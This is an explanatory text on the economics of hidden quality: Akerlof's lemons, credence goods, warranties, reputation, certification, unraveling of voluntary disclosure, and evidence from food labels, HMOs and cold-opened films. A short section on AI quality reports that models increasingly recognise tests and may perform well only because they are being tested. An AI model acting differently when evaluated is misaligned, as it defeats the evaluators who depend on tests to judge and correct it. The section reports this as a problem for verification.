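# Warranties, Reputation, Certification and Voluntary Disclosure as Remedies for Hidden Quality

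## What is hidden quality, and what does it take to verify it?

Hidden quality is a property of a product that the seller knows better than the buyer at the time of sale. The owner of a used car knows how it starts on cold mornings, a surgeon knows how earlier patients fared, and a company that trains an AI model has seen test results that its customers have not. Economists study hidden quality as part of the field of asymmetric information, which took its modern form in the 1970s, but traders had practical answers long before. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a survey of the research, dates the Chicago Board of Trade's system for grading wheat to 1848. In 1894, American fire insurers set up a bureau that tested electrical fittings for a fee.

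Sellers have four main remedies. They can disclose what they can prove, or give a warranty, which is a promise to pay or repair if a stated failure occurs. They can also protect a reputation on which their future sales depend, or pay a certifier, a third party that examines the product and reports on it to others. Each remedy works only if someone can check something, and the four differ in who must check and when.

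### The market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the standard statement of the problem, using "lemon" in its American slang sense of a bad car. Suppose the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car of quality $x$ at $x$, while a buyer values it at $\tfrac{3}{2}x$, so almost every car ought to be sold. Buyers know how quality is distributed but not the quality of any particular car.

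At a price of 1, only owners whose cars have quality 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer then has quality 1/2, which is worth 3/4 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. If the price drops to 3/4, the owners of the better cars withdraw, the average quality falls to 3/8, and buyers will pay only 9/16. At any price $p$ up to 2, the average quality on offer is $p/2$, which buyers value at $\tfrac{3}{4}p$, less than the price. Above 2, every car is for sale, but a buyer would pay at most 3/2. So no car sells at any price, and the market loses the half a unit of value per car that trade would have created on average.

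This is adverse selection, in which good products leave a market because buyers who cannot tell them from bad ones pay only for average quality. Nobody in the example lies, because ignorance on one side is enough to cause it.

### What a buyer can see, and when

Real buyers usually know more than the ones in the example, and they often learn a product's quality by using it. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which a buyer can inspect in the shop, from experience goods, whose quality the buyer learns through use. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot judge reliably even after using it.

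Their typical case was repair. Chiu and Karni (2020) write in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* that the customer can usually judge afterwards whether a service was sufficient to solve the problem, but not whether it was necessary. A car owner can tell that the car runs after a repair, but not whether a ten-minute adjustment would have been enough. Other credence goods involve no diagnosis. For example, a laboratory can establish whether a herbal capsule contains the herb on its label, but the person who swallows it generally can't.

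Sellers do seem to exploit this. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which an average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Doctors' families differ from other families in more than medical knowledge, so that comparison is only suggestive. A field experiment on taxi rides in Athens, which Chiu and Karni describe, comes closer to isolating the effect of customers' knowledge. Drivers took passengers on longer detours when the passengers knew less about the best routes.

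These categories fit properties better than whole products. Nelson, in *Advertising as Information*, writes of search qualities and experience qualities, and one car can have both. A buyer can see its colour in the showroom and learn its fuel consumption after a month, but may never find out whether last year's gearbox repair was needed.

### What "verifiable" means

A property is verifiable if someone other than the seller can confirm it. This definition does not specify who can confirm it, whether they can do so before or after the sale, or how precisely.

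*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) contrasts a claim that is easy to verify with one that is not. A diamond seller can state a stone's weight and promise to take it back if an objective party finds it lighter. Checking the weight costs little, and any two people with a good scale will agree. A doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world is harder to verify, partly because "best" has no definite meaning. The doctor could instead give a detailed account of his work on ulcers, but the patient might need four years of medical school to follow it. He may well be right, but he can prove only where he trained, his class standing and how many malpractice suits he faces, and these facts are evidence of his quality but don't settle it.

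A buyer can also know something that no court can confirm. Grossman's example is a seller's claim that a product will make the buyer happy. Darby (1975), in *Qualitative Information, Reputation, and Monopolistic Competition*, concludes that the law can enforce only contract terms that are explicit and demonstrable to a disinterested outsider, and that both sides often know things after a deal that do not meet this standard. An expert may see what both the buyer and the judge miss, but then the buyer has to trust the expert.

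It matters a lot which facts the buyer can verify, because a dishonest seller can shift the fraud to whatever the buyer still cannot check. Dulleck and Kerschbamer give the example of a garage. Suppose the customer cannot see the work but pays only if the car runs afterwards. A dishonest garage will do the cheap repair and bill for the expensive one, because doing the expensive one would only add to its costs. If the customer asks to keep the replaced part, the garage can no longer bill for work it didn't do, but it will replace sound parts whenever the expensive repair is more profitable. To prevent that too, the customer must be able to recognise a worn part.

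A diamond's buyer does not have to weigh it before paying. A check after the sale protects him if he can still find the seller and if money can make up for the loss. If either condition fails, someone has to check before the sale. Car brakes need checking beforehand, for example, because a court award cannot make up for a driver's death.

People most often overlook the need for exactness. Anyone can count the oranges in a box, but reliability is a probability, and a single observation reveals little about a probability. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of sound cars and 20% of poor cars break down within a year. One breakdown multiplies the odds that a car is poor by four, while a trouble-free year barely changes them. The owner of a fleet of 500 identical cars can judge their quality much better, because he should expect about 25 breakdowns in a year if the cars are sound and about 100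 if they are poor.

Verifying that a product rarely fails takes many trials. To conclude with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a tester needs roughly 30,000 independent trials without a failure, under conditions that resemble real use. Even a visible failure may be a poor guide to quality. Darby points out that how often a car needs repair depends on how its owner drives it, and Dranove and Jin mention the motorist who cannot determine why the brakes wore out early.

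### What each remedy needs

Disclosure requires a statement that an outsider can prove or disprove, before or after the sale, and some penalty for lying. Dranove and Jin count a seller's own report as disclosure only if someone can verify it independently, as with the diamond's weight. Other claims, such as the doctor's boast, are marketing. Whether a seller who could prove its quality will choose to do so is a separate question, and Grossman's answer was surprisingly optimistic.

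A warranty can work without proof of quality if both parties can observe a failure, a court can confirm it, and it is more likely with a bad product than with a good one. Grossman gives the example of a lawyer who, instead of explaining every case he ever lost, charges the client $1,000 if he loses and $10,000 if he wins. The client can observe the verdict even though the lawyer's skill is hard to judge. However, Dranove and Jin observe that sellers give warranties on cars and televisions but not on diapers or light bulbs, where making a claim costs too much relative to the price. Hospitals almost never give them. Warranties also typically cover only outright failure, so they don't help buyers distinguish adequate products from excellent ones.

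Reputation relies least on courts, because only the buyer has to observe the quality. Darby sees this as the reason branded sellers do well where contracts cannot specify what matters. In Akerlof's account of brand names, disappointed customers retaliate by buying less in future. But the observation must reach later buyers, either because the same customer returns or because customers tell others. Reputation therefore works poorly for open-heart surgery, which few people buy twice. It works even less well for credence goods, because customers have no reliable observation to pass on. A garage that replaces gearboxes unnecessarily may still have an excellent reputation because it is polite and punctual.

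Certification leaves the job of verifying quality to an examiner, who needs a test whose results rise and fall with quality. It seems well suited to credence goods, since a certifier can have expertise that buyers lack and can pool the experience of thousands of them. Its main weakness is that the test may not measure quality directly. Licensing, for instance, usually checks inputs such as training, so a licence is evidence of good work only to the extent that training predicts it. Buyers also need a reason to trust the examiner, whom the seller may be paying.

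### Harm to people outside the sale

All four remedies influence the seller through what buyers will pay, so they have no effect on a quality that buyers do not care about. A seller discloses to earn a higher price, honours a warranty it offered to win the sale, protects its reputation to secure later sales, and buys a certificate because customers look for one.

Suppose a better brake costs $20 and spares pedestrians, on average, $100 of injury over the life of the car. A buyer who bears none of that injury will not pay extra for the brake even with perfect proof that it works, so verification alone does not solve the problem. Grossman's model has the same limit because it ranks qualities by what the consumer would pay. Two qualities that fetch the same price may differ greatly in their effect on pedestrians, but Grossman remarks only that it makes no difference to the consumer which is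 the true one.

The law can change this by making drivers compensate the people they hit. A driver will then pay up to $100 for the brake and will want evidence that it works, so all four remedies become useful again. If the manufacturer must pay instead, it has its own reason to fit the brake, provided that courts can trace injuries to the missing brake. Buyers may also want the brake because they care about strangers or would be embarrassed by an accident. Without any of these pressures, even fully informed buyers can choose products that hurt other people.

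### Three kinds of AI quality

An AI developer is a company that trains AI models and releases them or sells access to them. A model's quality covers several properties, which differ sharply in who could observe them.

| Property | Who could observe it | When | What the observation establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a defined task | The developer, or any buyer or outside expert who has sample cases with known answers | Before the sale, and again in use | A success rate for cases like the samples |
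| Rare severe failures | The victim, for a single failure; the developer or a large operator, for the rate, if they keep records; an expert, for the cause | Mostly after release, once use is heavy enough | That a failure happened; its frequency only statistically |
| Behaviour outside tests | Users, for results they can judge; the developer, through records of real use | After release | What the model did in the situations that someone examined |

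Accuracy is easier to verify than the other qualities, provided the buyer has the right answers to compare against. A firm that wants a model to sort invoices can test it on 1,000 of its own and count the correct results. If 950 are correct, the true rate for similar invoices is probably within about 1.5 percentage points of 95%. But for someone who asks a model about a drug interaction and can't check the reply, even accuracy is a credence quality.

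The calculation behind the 30,000 trials also applies to rare severe failures. One customer may use a model for years without seeing a failure that a developer with millions of users sees every week. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judge in the second *International AI Safety Report* that current techniques can lower failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes uses require.

Behaviour outside tests is harder still to verify, because testing is the obvious way to check a product. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before release do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in real use. They also report that it has become more common for models to recognise when they are being tested. A model, unlike a car's brakes, may therefore perform well only because it is being tested.

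AI also does not fully fit the definition of hidden quality. The owner of Akerlof's used car knows whether it is a lemon, but an AI developer knows only some of what buyers would like to know. Developers do know more than their customers about test results and past incidents, for example, and Bengio and colleagues note that developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves. They add that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood and that new capabilities sometimes appear unpredictably. Someone therefore has to discover some of what buyers want to know before developers can disclose it.

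People other than the buyers can also be at risk. Bengio and colleagues document misuse that includes scams, blackmail and cyberattacks, whose victims may never have bought anything from the developer.

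## When does a seller who can prove quality reveal it unasked?

A seller with an excellent product has an obvious reason to prove its quality. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, and Grossman, in the paper that compares the diamond seller with the doctor, independently argued that nearly every other seller has a reason too. Once the best sellers have proved their quality, buyers think less of those who have not. The best of the remaining sellers then gain by proving theirs, and this process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only the worst are silent. As in the market for lemons, buyers judge unproven goods by their average quality, but good sellers who have proof show it instead of leaving the market.

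Parts of the argument are older. According to Levin, Peck and Ye's *Quality Disclosure and Competition* (2005), Viscusi showed in 1978 that sellers who must pay to prove their quality will do so only if it is above some threshold. In a 1980 paper on takeover bids, Grossman and Oliver Hart published a version of the argument in which proof is free, and Grossman generalised it a year later.

### The box of apples

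Grossman's example is a monopolist who sells closed boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller may leave the label blank or write anything true on it, such as "at least three apples" on a box of fifty.

A buyer who sees a blank label should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have written "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer should read "at least six" as exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". A vague label therefore earns the seller no more than an exact one, so the seller might as well state the exact number.

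Buyers cannot go on assuming that an unlabelled box holds any apples, even though the average box might hold fifty.

### A proof with five qualities

Suppose a product is worth 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 to any buyer, with equal probability. The seller knows the value and can either prove it for free or stay silent. Buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth.

| Qualities that buyers expect to be silent | Price of a silent seller's product | Sellers who gain by proving their quality |
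|---|---|---|
| 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 | 50 | 75 and 100 |
| 0, 25, 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 0, 25 | 12.50 | 25 |
| 0 | 0 | None |

Buyers and sellers don't have to go through these rounds in real time, because they can work out where the process ends. If sellers of two or more different qualities stayed silent, buyers would pay them all the group's average value. That is less than the best seller's product is worth, so that seller would gain by proving its quality. Only sellers of a single quality can therefore remain silent, and it has to be the worst quality. If only sellers of quality 50 were silent, for example, buyers would pay 50 to any silent seller, and sellers of quality 0 and 25 would go silent to collect it.

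The proportion of products at each quality level does not matter. Suppose that of every 100 products, 96 were worth 100 and the other four were worth 0, 25, 50 and 75. If no seller proved quality, every product would sell for the average value, 97.50. A seller whose product was worth 100 would still gain 2.50 by proving it. Once all 96 had done so, the price of a product of unproven quality would fall to 37.50.

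Milgrom's proof also covers vague reports. In his model, the seller has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal each one or report it precisely or vaguely, but may not lie. Any seller can get at least what its product is worth by reporting everything. Buyers whose expectations are right on average pay the average worth, which is 50 in the example. No seller can therefore get more than its product is worth, because then the average payment would exceed the average worth. So buyers must be able to infer the product's worth even from a vague report.

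Disclosure could still fail if buyers ignored every report and sellers therefore reported nothing useful. This would be a Nash equilibrium, the usual standard in game theory, because neither side could do better by changing its own behaviour alone. Milgrom rejects it because buyers would have to disregard solid proof that would change how much they want to buy. He therefore requires that buyers respond sensibly to any report, even an unexpected one.

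### Why a monopolist can't hide

Grossman thought the result reasonably obvious when many sellers compete, since a good seller wants to stand out from bad ones, but a monopolist has no rivals to stand out from. Monopoly is also common where buyers know least, because a new product often has a single maker with a patent. To give the monopolist the strongest reason to stay silent, Grossman assumed that it would never sell to the same customer twice and that its customers would never talk to later ones.

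The argument still holds for a monopolist, because buyers compare its silence with what it could have proved if its product were better. They can do this the first time they meet the seller, without having learned from experience that silent sellers disappoint, so the argument applies even where reputation has no effect.

The monopolist gains nothing on average from disclosing its product's quality. Before it learns that quality, it expects to earn 50 either way. But a promise to stay silent would be hard to keep, because if the product turned out to be worth 100, silence would cost the monopolist 50.

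### What the proof assumes

The argument assumes that sellers cannot lie, or face heavy penalties if they do, and that proof is free. It also assumes that buyers know the seller knows its own quality, agree on which products are better, and draw the right conclusion when a seller stays silent.

Grossman handles lying by letting sellers guarantee their statements, as the diamond seller does, and buyers treat any statement without a guarantee as silence. A large enough fine can also deter lying. In the five-quality example, a seller of quality 0 who claims 100 gains 100. If courts catch one such lie in five, the fine must exceed 500 to deter it, and the seller must still be around to pay.

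Full disclosure requires more than ruling out false statements. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can also verify the claim "I have reported everything I know", which he calls an extreme form of verification. This assumption is easy to accept for the weight of a diamond, which is a single number. It is much harder to accept for a product that the seller has examined in fifty ways, because an outsider can check every reported result without discovering the ones the seller left out.

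### When proof costs money

Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and proof costs 10. Let $x$ be the quality at which a seller is indifferent between proof and silence. Everyone below $x$ is silent, so buyers pay silent sellers the average of that group, $x/2$. Proof brings in $x$ and costs 10. Hence

$$x - 10 = \frac{x}{2}, \qquad x = 20.$$

Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, buyers pay the average quality they expect, and proving quality costs 10. The top 80% of sellers, those with quality above 20, prove it, and the rest receive 10 each, the average quality among them. A seller of quality 15 could prove it, but would keep only 5 after paying for the proof. In general the cutoff is twice the cost, so at a cost of 50 or more nobody discloses.

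Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) reached results of this kind. Jiang's (2023) lecture slides, *BA 932 Session 5 Verifiable Disclosure with Strategic Withholding*, derive Verrecchia's version, in which a company's value follows a bell curve and the cutoff again rises with the cost of disclosure. That cost is "proprietary", which usually means that competitors can exploit what the company reveals. Disclosure can therefore be expensive even if the company already has the proof on file.

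Unraveling can still occur when proof has a small cost, if the qualities are far enough apart. With the five qualities and a cost of 10, a seller of quality 25 keeps 15 by proving it, more than the 12.50 it would get by staying silent alongside the seller of quality 0. At a cost of 13, there are two stable outcomes. If buyers expect sellers of quality 25 to stay silent, they pay silent sellers 12.50, which is more than the 12 those sellers would keep by proving their quality. If buyers expect those sellers to prove their quality, they pay silent sellers nothing, so sellers of quality 25 prove it and keep 12.

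Shrestha, Subedi and Shrestha (2026) find a similar result in *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information*, where agents pay to certify how recent their information is. The difference in value between one age and the next shrinks as information gets older, so if certification costs anything, holders of sufficiently old information stay silent. At some costs, partial certification and complete silence are both possible.

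Spending on proof may also be wasteful. In the example with evenly spread quality, the 80% of sellers who disclose spend 10 each, an average of 8 across all sellers. Every product would have sold without proof, and buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth either way, so the spending only moves money from worse sellers to better ones. Levin and colleagues report Jovanovic's conclusion that there is too much disclosure and that a small subsidy for selling without it would raise welfare. In the example, a subsidy of 5 to each seller who doesn't disclose is only a transfer, but it raises the cutoff for disclosure to 30 and reduces average spending on proof from 8 to 7.

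That conclusion depends on every product selling even without proof. If owners instead value their products at two-thirds of what buyers would pay, as in Akerlof's used-car example, silent owners cannot sell at all, for the reason Akerlof gave. The owner of a product of quality $x$ then gains $x/3$ by selling with proof, and will pay for the proof if $x/3$ exceeds its cost of 10. Since the buyer pays full value, the owner's gain is the whole gain from the trade, so owners buy proof exactly when it is worth its cost to society.

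Competition can reduce disclosure. Levin and colleagues model two firms whose products differ both in quality and in a feature such as flavour, on which buyers' tastes differ. When one firm proves that its product is better, the other cuts its price, and the first can raise its own price by only a third of the improvement in its perceived quality. If quality runs from 0 to 1 and proof costs 0.1, each firm discloses only if its quality is above about 0.61. If proof costs more than about 0.18, neither firm ever discloses. A monopolist that makes both products discloses more on average, because it captures more of the benefit and has no rival to undercut it.

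### When the seller may not know

A seller that has never tested its product has no results to reveal, and it usually can't prove that it has none. Dye showed in 1985 that this lets sellers with bad results stay silent, because buyers can't distinguish them from sellers that never tested.

Keep quality evenly spread from 0 to 100, make proof free again, and let $p$ be the probability that a seller knows its quality. Silent sellers are now a mixture. Those who know nothing have products worth 50 on average, and those who are hiding a quality below the cutoff $y$ have products worth $y/2$ on average. A seller at the cutoff gets the same from proof as from silence, so

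$$y = \frac{(1-p)\cdot 50 + p\cdot\frac{y}{100}\cdot\frac{y}{2}}{(1-p) + p\cdot\frac{y}{100}}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad y = 100\cdot\frac{\sqrt{1-p}}{1+\sqrt{1-p}}.$$

| Probability that a seller knows its quality | Cutoff, and price of silence | Sellers hiding a result, as a share of all sellers | Sellers hiding a result, as a share of silent sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41 | 21% | 29% |
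| 0.9 | 24 | 22% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 9 | 9% | 90% |

Even when 99% of sellers know their quality, the worst 9% of those can stay silent and pass for sellers who don't know theirs. Raising the share of sellers who know their quality, $p$, from 0.5 to 0.9 hardly changes how many are hiding something, because silence becomes less attractive but more sellers know something they could hide.

Buyers don't lose on average, because the price already allows for sellers hiding low quality. Sellers who really don't know their quality do lose. Their products are worth 50 on average but sell for only 24 when $p = 0.9$. Such a seller would pay to show that it had never run a test, if anyone could verify that.

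Jiang infers that a manager is more likely to reveal bad news shortly before an earnings announcement, because by then investors assume he knows it. Bad news from elsewhere, such as other firms in the industry, can also prompt him to reveal his own.

In Dye's model, disclosure reveals the product's quality, so buyers are suspicious only of silence. In Shin's 1994 model, which Jiang also sets out, they are suspicious of good news as well. Suppose a product has a level from 1 to 6, all equally likely at the start, and there is a separate test of whether it reaches each level. The seller sees each test result with a probability of one half, publishes the passes and suppresses the failures. If the published results prove only that the product reaches at least level 3, a careful buyer gives level 3 a probability of 53% and level 6 less than 7%, because a level-6 product would have produced the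 same disclosure only if the seller had not seen the passes for levels 4, 5 and 6. A trusting buyer would give levels 3, 4, 5 and 6 a 25% chance each.

### Buyers who differ, and buyers who don't draw inferences

Unraveling begins with the best product and ends with the worst, so it requires buyers to rank the products the same way. For example, guests may think a guesthouse is equally likely to be on a lively street or a quiet one. Half of them would pay 100 for a lively street and 20 for a quiet one, and the other half have the opposite tastes. If the owner doesn't reveal the street, every guest expects a value of 60 and will pay it. If the owner announces that the street is lively, only half the guests will pay 100, which averages 50 per possible guest, less than the 60 from staying silent. The owner of a guesthouse on a quiet street faces the same choice, so both stay silent and guests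 learn nothing about the street from their silence.

A seller that knows each customer's tastes can also tell each one only what he will like. Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019) show in *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* that both the seller and its customers can benefit from this. Their results depend partly on whether customers realise that the seller has collected information about them.

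A seller can gain by not revealing high quality even when no buyer prefers the worse product, provided that some buyers care about quality more than others. Hotz and Xiao (2005), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, model two shops at opposite ends of a town, where the buyers who care more about quality live mostly near one shop. Suppose both shops sell excellent goods, but only the shop near those buyers has proved it. Those buyers shop there and the rest shop at the other end of town, so neither shop needs to cut its price to keep its customers. If the second shop also proves its quality, the two become closer substitutes and prices fall. The second shop may therefore earn more by letting buyers underrate its goods, even though proof is free.

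Other buyers don't consider what a seller's silence implies. Levin and colleagues describe a 2002 model by Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh in which naive buyers treat a silent seller as average. Suppose proof is free, quality is evenly spread, a fifth of buyers are naive, and each buyer pays what he believes the product is worth. Naive buyers then pay a silent seller 50, and the others pay half the cutoff. The resulting cutoff is about 17, almost as high as when proof cost 10. The naive buyers lose money here, whereas no buyer does in the cost model.

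Some buyers notice a disclosure but cannot understand it, like the patient of Grossman's ulcer doctor. Fishman and Hagerty (2003) showed that even good sellers may not disclose if there are such buyers. Daughety and Reinganum (2007), in *Communicating Quality*, explain how these buyers can sometimes rely on buyers who do understand. If most customers understand the disclosure, a bad seller who disclosed and charged a high price would lose those customers, so a high price together with a disclosure signals quality even to customers who can't understand it.

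### Sellers who run many tests and report the best

A seller with many results can mislead buyers without making a false statement. In one version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a limited number of results. The seller reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one reported.

Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, ask whether results selected by the seller are better or worse evidence than the same number picked at random. They compare the seller to an exam candidate who chooses which questions to answer. They find that this choice can help the examiner, if the examiner knows how many questions the candidate chose from.

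Suppose a test score equals true quality plus an error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of ten scores is on average about 15 points too high, but a buyer who knows there were ten tests can subtract 15. The remaining error has a standard deviation of just under 6, so the adjusted score is a better guide to quality than the score from a single test. Very high scores are rare under a bell curve, so the maximum varies less than a single result.

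With other kinds of error, selection makes the reported score less precise. Suppose most errors are small but a few are large and upward, following an exponential distribution with the same standard deviation of 10. The best of ten scores is then about 29 points too high, with a standard deviation of about 12. More tests make the best score more likely to be a fluke. Di Tillio and colleagues show that as the number of tests grows without limit, true quality can be inferred exactly from the best score if errors follow a bell curve, but not if they are exponential.

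How a seller selects results also matters. A seller might repeat a test until the product clears some bar and then report that score. Di Tillio and colleagues find that when results follow a bell curve, showing an evaluator only results above a bar makes the evidence less informative, while reporting the best of a known number of results makes it more informative. Good and bad products alike will usually clear a high bar by only a little.

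All of this assumes that buyers know how the seller selected its results. A buyer who believes the seller ran one test when it ran ten will overrate the product by 15 points. If the seller keeps the number secret, sensible buyers will assume it ran as many tests as was profitable and discount its score to match. An honest seller who ran the test once then gets the same discount, much like the uninformed seller in Dye's model.

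If buyers know that there were ten tests and the seller is free to show them all, the original argument applies again. Buyers assume each missing result is bad, so the seller reveals everything. An evaluator may not want to see every result, because checking them costs money. Di Tillio and colleagues show that the evaluator can do better by committing in advance to a fixed number of results and letting the seller choose which to submit, at least when the distribution is a bell curve and testing is cheap enough for the seller.

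### What follows for mandatory disclosure

If all five assumptions hold, a law that forces sellers to disclose adds nothing, because buyers already know the quality of every product. The result still depends on a law against lying, or on guarantees that courts will enforce.

Grossman thought a broad disclosure mandate could do harm even when disclosure would otherwise be free. American securities law requires a company that issues stock to disclose every fact material to a buyer. After a loss, shareholders can claim that the company left something out and search its records for evidence. Companies protect themselves by disclosing so much that buyers struggle to find what matters. He thought such laws were useful where buyers don't know what to ask. A house, for example, has so many possible defects that proving the absence of each would be very expensive, and making the seller report the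 ones he knows about is cheaper.

Disclosure costs complicate the case for a mandate, and Grossman urged extreme caution in applying his policy conclusion to costly disclosure. In the example with a cost of 10, a mandate would make the silent 20% of sellers pay for proof too, adding an average of 2 per seller across the market with no gain to buyers.

Older models conclude that disclosure is wasteful. Daughety and Reinganum trace this conclusion to two assumptions, that better products cost no more to make and that each buyer wants a single unit at a price known in advance. When they change both, a firm whose better product costs more to make can signal its quality by charging a high price, but it then sells fewer units. Proof would let it lower the price and sell more. The firm weighs the cost of proof against its own profit and ignores buyers' gains, so it discloses too rarely, and a mandate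 or a well-designed subsidy can raise total welfare.

More disclosure may also benefit buyers without benefiting society as a whole. In the model by Levin and colleagues, firms disclose more than is best for society, given the cost of disclosure, yet consumers would be better off if the law required still more. Levin and colleagues suggest that this is why the public likes mandates while economists' models often find disclosure excessive. A mandate may also lower prices where firms had stayed silent to avoid competing, as in the model by Hotz and Xiao. Hotz and Xiao mention that American restaurants strongly opposed a 1998 plan to make those in Los Angeles County display hygiene grades, which suggests that good restaurants can profit from silence.

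The case for mandatory disclosure is stronger when buyers are naive, because sellers of poor products then profit from buyers' mistakes. When buyers' tastes differ, the case depends on what else is for sale. If a town has only one guesthouse, requiring it to say whether its street is lively or quiet drives away the half of guests who prefer the other kind. If the town also has a guesthouse on the other kind of street, those guests can stay there instead.

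A law requiring disclosure can lead to less of it when sellers choose whether to test their products. Levin and colleagues summarise a 1985 model by Matthews and Postlewaite in which testing and disclosure are both free. Without a mandate, nobody believes a seller who claims not to have tested, so it tests and discloses. If the law makes sellers reveal whatever they know, a seller who discloses nothing can credibly claim not to have tested, and buyers will treat its product as average. Testing then gains the seller nothing on average, so even a small fee deters it. To prevent this, the law would have to require testing as well as disclosure. If sellers can repeat the test, the law would also have to make them register each attempt before they know the result, so that buyers can tell how many there were.

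## Do real sellers disclose, and do buyers distrust silence?

Many sellers stay silent even when they could prove their quality at little cost. Dranove and Jin conclude from their survey that unraveling often fails to occur. Sellers can also stay silent because disclosure is costly, because of competition from rivals, or because they don't know their own quality, so their silence doesn't prove that buyers are naive. To learn how buyers interpret silence, researchers have to compare what buyers pay silent sellers with what those sellers' products are worth. Few data sets allow this comparison, and most show only which sellers are silent.

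### Salad dressing before and after compulsory labels

Nutrition labels were voluntary for most American foods until the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 required them. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, combined label information with supermarket scanner data from before and after the change. While labels were voluntary, every low-fat salad dressing had one, but most of the fattier dressings did not.

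So unraveling began as the theory predicts but stopped early. Fat content still varied widely among the unlabelled dressings. A shopper who correctly read a missing label as "not low-fat" could not tell a moderately fatty dressing from a very fatty one. Mathios found that sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly after labels became compulsory.

The fall in sales doesn't establish that shoppers had been naive, because sales could also fall if shoppers were right about unlabelled dressings on average but didn't know which ones had the most fat. Suppose unlabelled dressings contain between 6 and 18 grams of fat per serving, and shoppers correctly assume an average of 12. A dressing whose new label shows 18 grams will then lose some sales.

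It is harder to explain why the middling brands had no labels. A label costs little to print, and a maker whose dressing had 8 grams of fat should have wanted to set it apart from those with 18. Perhaps shoppers rarely noticed that a label was missing. Or perhaps enough of them liked rich dressings that a label would not have helped the maker, in which case buyers did not all rank the products the same way.

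### Health plans that could publish their results

Health maintenance organizations (HMOs) are American health insurers that generally pay only for care from doctors in their own network. Their members find it hard to judge whether the care is good. In 1991 the National Committee for Quality Assurance, an independent non-profit, began to inspect and accredit HMOs that applied. From 1996 it also invited all HMOs to release standard statistics, such as breast cancer screening rates, along with patient survey results. In *Competition and disclosure incentives*, Jin (2005) followed 901 HMOs from 1991 to 1998.

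| Form of disclosure | Cost to the HMO | HMOs taking part | Their share of HMO patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | A $10,000 fee and $20,000 to $90,000 of preparation | 36% by the end of 1998 | 69% |
| Public release of statistics and survey results | No fee, but the HMO must collect the data | About 30% a year, 1996 to 1998 | About 50% |

These costs look small next to an insurer's revenue. Full accreditation lasted three years, so even at $100,000 it would have cost an HMO with 50,000 members about 67 cents per member per year. But the systems needed to gather data from hundreds of doctors may have cost much more. Larger HMOs were more likely to disclose, as one would expect if much of the cost does not depend on a plan's size.

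Competition had a mixed relationship with disclosure. Jin compared counties with different numbers of HMOs and followed each county over time, controlling for factors such as income and health risks. Where more HMOs competed, the first application for accreditation came earlier, and it was more likely that at least one HMO disclosed. However, a smaller proportion of the HMOs disclosed, and it was less likely that all of them did. Jin cautions that these are correlations, since unmeasured local conditions may affect both whether an HMO enters a county and whether it discloses.

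She attributes this to HMOs using disclosure to set themselves apart from their rivals. The published ratings were coarse. More than 60% of applicants received full accreditation, and the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* sorted HMOs into a handful of star ratings. Patients seemed to respond to overall ratings but not to the detailed statistics. The first accredited HMO in a county therefore stood out, while the fifth looked much like the other four and might do better to compete on price.

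Jung (2010), in *Incentives for Voluntary Disclosure of Quality Information in HMO Markets*, suggests that HMOs may also stay silent to avoid attracting expensive customers. An HMO that proves it treats diabetes well may attract more diabetics, whose care costs more than their premiums bring in. The unraveling argument assumes that a seller gains when buyers think better of its product, but this HMO might lose.

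Patients had good reason to be wary of the silent HMOs. Scanlon, Swaminathan, Chernew and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and health plan performance*, found that HMOs that published their results performed significantly better than those that did not, on both the clinical statistics and the patient survey. Yet the silent HMOs still had about half of all HMO patients. It's hard to say how much of this reflected misplaced trust, because many Americans get insurance through an employer that offers only a few plans.

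The published statistics were also less reliable than the theory requires. HMOs reported the clinical figures themselves, and the Committee did not require an audit until 1998. Before then only some HMOs hired auditors, and Jin notes that neither she nor consumers knew which figures the auditors had checked.

### Films that critics could not review

Film releases come closer to a direct test of how buyers interpret silence. Audiences pay before they know whether a film is good, and reviews and audience ratings later provide a measure of its quality. Studios usually show a film to critics in advance but sometimes withhold it until release, which the trade calls a cold opening. In *To Review or Not to Review?*, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) studied 1,303 widely released films and found that those with cold openings earned 10 to 30% more at the domestic box office than otherwise expected.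 They also found signs that audiences were disappointed.

Brown, Camerer and Lovallo point out in a companion paper that unreviewed films tend to be below average. An audience that understood this would have expected less of such films before buying tickets and would not have been disappointed. The extra revenue and the disappointment suggest that some people drew no conclusion from a missing review.

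An earlier draft of *To Review or Not to Review?*, based on 856 films, put the gain at 15% and found none in foreign markets or in DVD sales. This fits the explanation well, because by the time a film comes out on DVD, anyone can look up the reviews, and the studio no longer benefits from having withheld it from critics.

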